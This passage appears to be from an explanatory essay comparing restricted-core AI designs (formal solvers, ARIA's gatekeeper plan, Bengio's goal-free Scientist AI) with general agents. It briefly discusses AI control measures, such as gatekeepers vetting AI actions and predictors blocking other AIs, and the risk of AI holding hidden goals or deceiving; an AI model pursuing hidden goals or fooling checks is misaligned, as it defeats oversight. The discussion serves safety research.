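General agents may outperform such systems even when requests are already formal. They already compete strongly in software. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British government research programme, Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The model had an existing program to copy, which settled most questions about what the new one should do.

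New software seldom comes with such a complete description, and tests cover only some cases. A proof can cover all of them, but someone first has to write down what the program must do. Ammann mentions a project at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that showed the value of this extra work: verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Historically, larger systems have required disproportionately more proof effort, and those running the programme hope AI can change that.

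### Work that an expert has to formalize first

Engineering simulation is an example of what a modest translator can do after experts have done the formal work. Upadhyay and Reinhart (2026), in *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS*, built a system that calculates how a part bends, heats or cracks. A language model turns the engineer's description into a form with a fixed set of fields. Ordinary software then matches the form to one of five solver templates written by people, one for each kind of physics. The language model never writes the solver's equations, although it may write code for unusual shapes.

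The model filled in a valid form on the first attempt for nine of 15 test descriptions, and for all 15 after error messages and retries. It chose the right kind of physics every time and got 97.1% of the fields right. It also produced nine of ten unusual shapes correctly. In one demonstration, the system analysed a steel bracket with a bolt hole from a single description in 87.5 seconds. Upadhyay and Reinhart contrast these results with ALL-FEM, in which language models write the solver code themselves. Its best version succeeded on about 72% of 39 problems. The two systems were tested on different problems, and 15 descriptions are too few to give a reliable success rate.

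A valid form can still describe the wrong part. If an engineer asks about an "aerospace bracket" without naming the material, the translator may fill in a particular aluminium alloy. The validator would accept the alloy because its properties are physically possible, and an engineer with a titanium bracket would get a correct analysis of an aluminium one. The engineer can catch this by reading the form, which is much shorter than solver code.

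*GranularGPT* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for simulating materials made of many grains, such as sand. The system limits the language model to what the solver supports and lets users inspect and change the specification before the simulation runs. Both systems use conventional programs as solvers and split the work for reliability. Even so, they show that a restricted-core layout can be practical if the field is narrow enough.

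These systems cover only the kinds of problem they have templates for, so an expert has to write and review a sixth template before they can handle a sixth kind of physics. The developer does this work once, and every later user benefits. Templates suit business problems less well because the rules keep changing. According to *OptiAgent* (2026), turning a description into a precise optimization model is very costly and takes a specialist, which keeps many companies from using solvers. *EvoOpt-LLM* (2026) also notes that companies have to add new rules to models already in use without breaking them.

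Upkeep can determine whether a formal model saves time overall. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's experts spend 200 hours building a model that saves four hours on every job. The model breaks even after 50 jobs. If rule changes require another 40 hours of expert work every 20 jobs, the net saving falls to two hours a job, and the model breaks even after 100 jobs. If a general agent lets staff do each job three hours faster without the model, the model saves only one more hour a job, which is less than the two hours of upkeep, so it never breaks even. General agents could also reduce the upkeep by updating the model, but the company would then be relying on a strong translator again.

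Few published figures show how much it costs to write a formal specification. In mathematics, the specialists who prepared the FATE problems spent up to about 50 minutes on each formal statement. At an assumed $100 an hour, 50 minutes costs $83, about ten times the $8 per problem that it cost to run the h1 system on the 2026 IMO. The two sets of problems differ, and the FATE statements were prepared with unusual care, but the comparison suggests that stating a problem formally can cost more than proving it.

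In industry, public money has paid for some of the work. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a team, led by the start-up HASH, that wanted to apply AI to the supply of medicines. *Safeguarded AI*, the web page of the ARIA programme that Ammann directs, says the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in that supply chain before it could build its mathematical models and pick the most promising uses. A company that had to fund the interviews itself would probably compare their cost with a subscription to a general agent.

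### Work that never becomes fully formal

Most office and policy work has no complete formal statement. A manager who asks for a tactful reply to an angry customer could not list the conditions that make it tactful. Bengio and colleagues think it is impossible to state the line between right and wrong conduct formally without listing every case. They compare the problem to drafting laws without loopholes.

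Ammann's plan has the same difficulty with public decisions. A formal specification for a power grid or a clinical trial has to settle how much risk is acceptable, and the people who bear the risk disagree about that. The programme funds research on how groups could deliberate over such choices and combine their preferences, and Ammann lists this as an open challenge. For models of epidemics or the economy, Ammann suggests checking whether they are consistent instead of whether they are correct.

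A solver can still help with parts of this work. Once a health ministry has decided who gets a vaccine first, planning the deliveries is a formal problem. But a ministry that uses a general agent for its letters, summaries and briefings already has that agent when it needs to plan deliveries. A separate system would have to plan them enough better to justify a second purchase. There seems to be no published estimate of how much paid work is formal, could become formal or never will, so nobody can say how large a market this leaves.

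High-level decisions may be an exception. Hubinger argues, about a different proposal, that an organization makes few such decisions, so it is practical to have a person make each one with better information. He adds that people might pay a premium for a human decision-maker, perhaps because others find a human easier to negotiate with. A restricted-core system could supply the calculations and leave the judgement to the person.

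### Scientist AI keeps the knowledge and drops the goals

Yoshua Bengio proposes a different restriction. His Scientist AI would learn about everything, including people, but would have no goals. It would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given its training data. Bengio and colleagues foresee it helping scientists, blocking dangerous actions by other AIs, and helping researchers design safer and more capable AI, the last of which STEM AI could not do.

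Because the system handles statements in ordinary language, it doesn't need a formal version of each request. It could estimate the chance that a new tax will raise unemployment, a question that would be hard to express in a restricted-core design. But it gives up the protection that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, since a system that predicts deception well has to understand deception. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rely instead on training, which must never reward the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Under stated assumptions, they prove that such training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through hidden goals.

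The proposal has its own translation problem, because software must label every source as either a claim someone made or an established fact before training. If the predictor reads a sentence such as "AI will never surpass humans", it should learn that somebody wrote it, not that it is true. The 2026 paper lists requirements for this labelling but provides no finished method. The software would treat most texts as claims by default, so a labelling mistake would more often lose information than teach the predictor a falsehood.

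Whether Scientist AI could compete is also uncertain. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on narrow problems with short theories, and that nobody had shown they would scale further. The training rule excludes rewarding a system for achieving results, which is one of the main ways companies now build agents. The system also only answers questions, while many customers want an AI that can do things like book flights or fix programs.

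To meet that demand, separate code would take actions and use the predictor to reject risky ones. The published safety argument does not cover these larger systems. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from Bengio's nonprofit, describes them as the direction of its current research. The same pressure that could push a restricted-core developer towards a stronger translator therefore seems to push Scientist AI towards more agency. LawZero has raised over $35 million from backers including the Gates Foundation. With such funding, it doesn't need to win customers immediately, but the amount is small compared with the private investment in general agents that Bengio and colleagues describe.

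### ARIA stops funding specialized AI

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme offers a closer test of the restricted-core idea, because it had planned to fund the specialized AI itself. In its first version, published in early 2024, teams would train AI to produce solutions with mathematical guarantees for fields such as energy and transport. A "gatekeeper", a system that checks proposed actions against a formal specification, would approve each solution. The programme hoped to show that this approach was profitable enough to build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through gatekeepers.

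In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of its Safeguarded AI programme that would have funded specialized AI. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected no teams. General models had improved so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the required abilities by default. ARIA moved £18 million from this work to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs.

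The programme later dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. The original plan allowed for the possibility that companies would keep the most dangerous general models off the open market, so that customers who wanted such power would have to go through a gatekeeper. ARIA changed course because, it says, events have falsified this hypothesis. Customers can buy the general model directly, and so may skip the solver. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

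This is strong evidence that one well-funded and sympathetic organization no longer considered separate solvers a good investment. It is weaker evidence against human-blindness, because the programme never aimed for that. The new plan keeps the proof checker, has large numbers of general agents write the proofs, and puts more effort into translation. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people write a specification, find what they left out and audit the result, and is leaving AI companies to improve the solvers.

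### Whether buyers pay extra for a proof

A formal solver could still win customers if they valued its guarantees highly enough. Ammann argues that organizations fail to adopt useful AI because they cannot trust it, and the programme chooses fields where mature systems could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. These are a funder's hopes, though, and direct evidence on prices is hard to find. Rivin's formalization service suggests he expects customers, but his write-up doesn't establish what they would pay.

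The best-documented buyers are governments. DARPA paid for the verified helicopter software, and ARIA is paying for new work on secure systems. ARIA says it backs projects that are unlikely to happen without its help, so its spending implies that private buyers were not yet paying enough. That may change as AI makes both cyberattacks and proofs cheaper. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where a single flaw could do serious damage.

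He also says that the companies that build general models have an immediate use for formal tools. They want difficult new tasks for training, and a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests. ARIA plans to release its tools for them to use for free, which would help general agents get better at producing proofs.

General agents could therefore charge any premium for a proof that restricted-core systems could, because a general agent working in Lean can deliver the same theorem with the same guarantee. A human-blind solver could charge more only to buyers who worry about what an AI might do while it works, as well as whether its answer is right.
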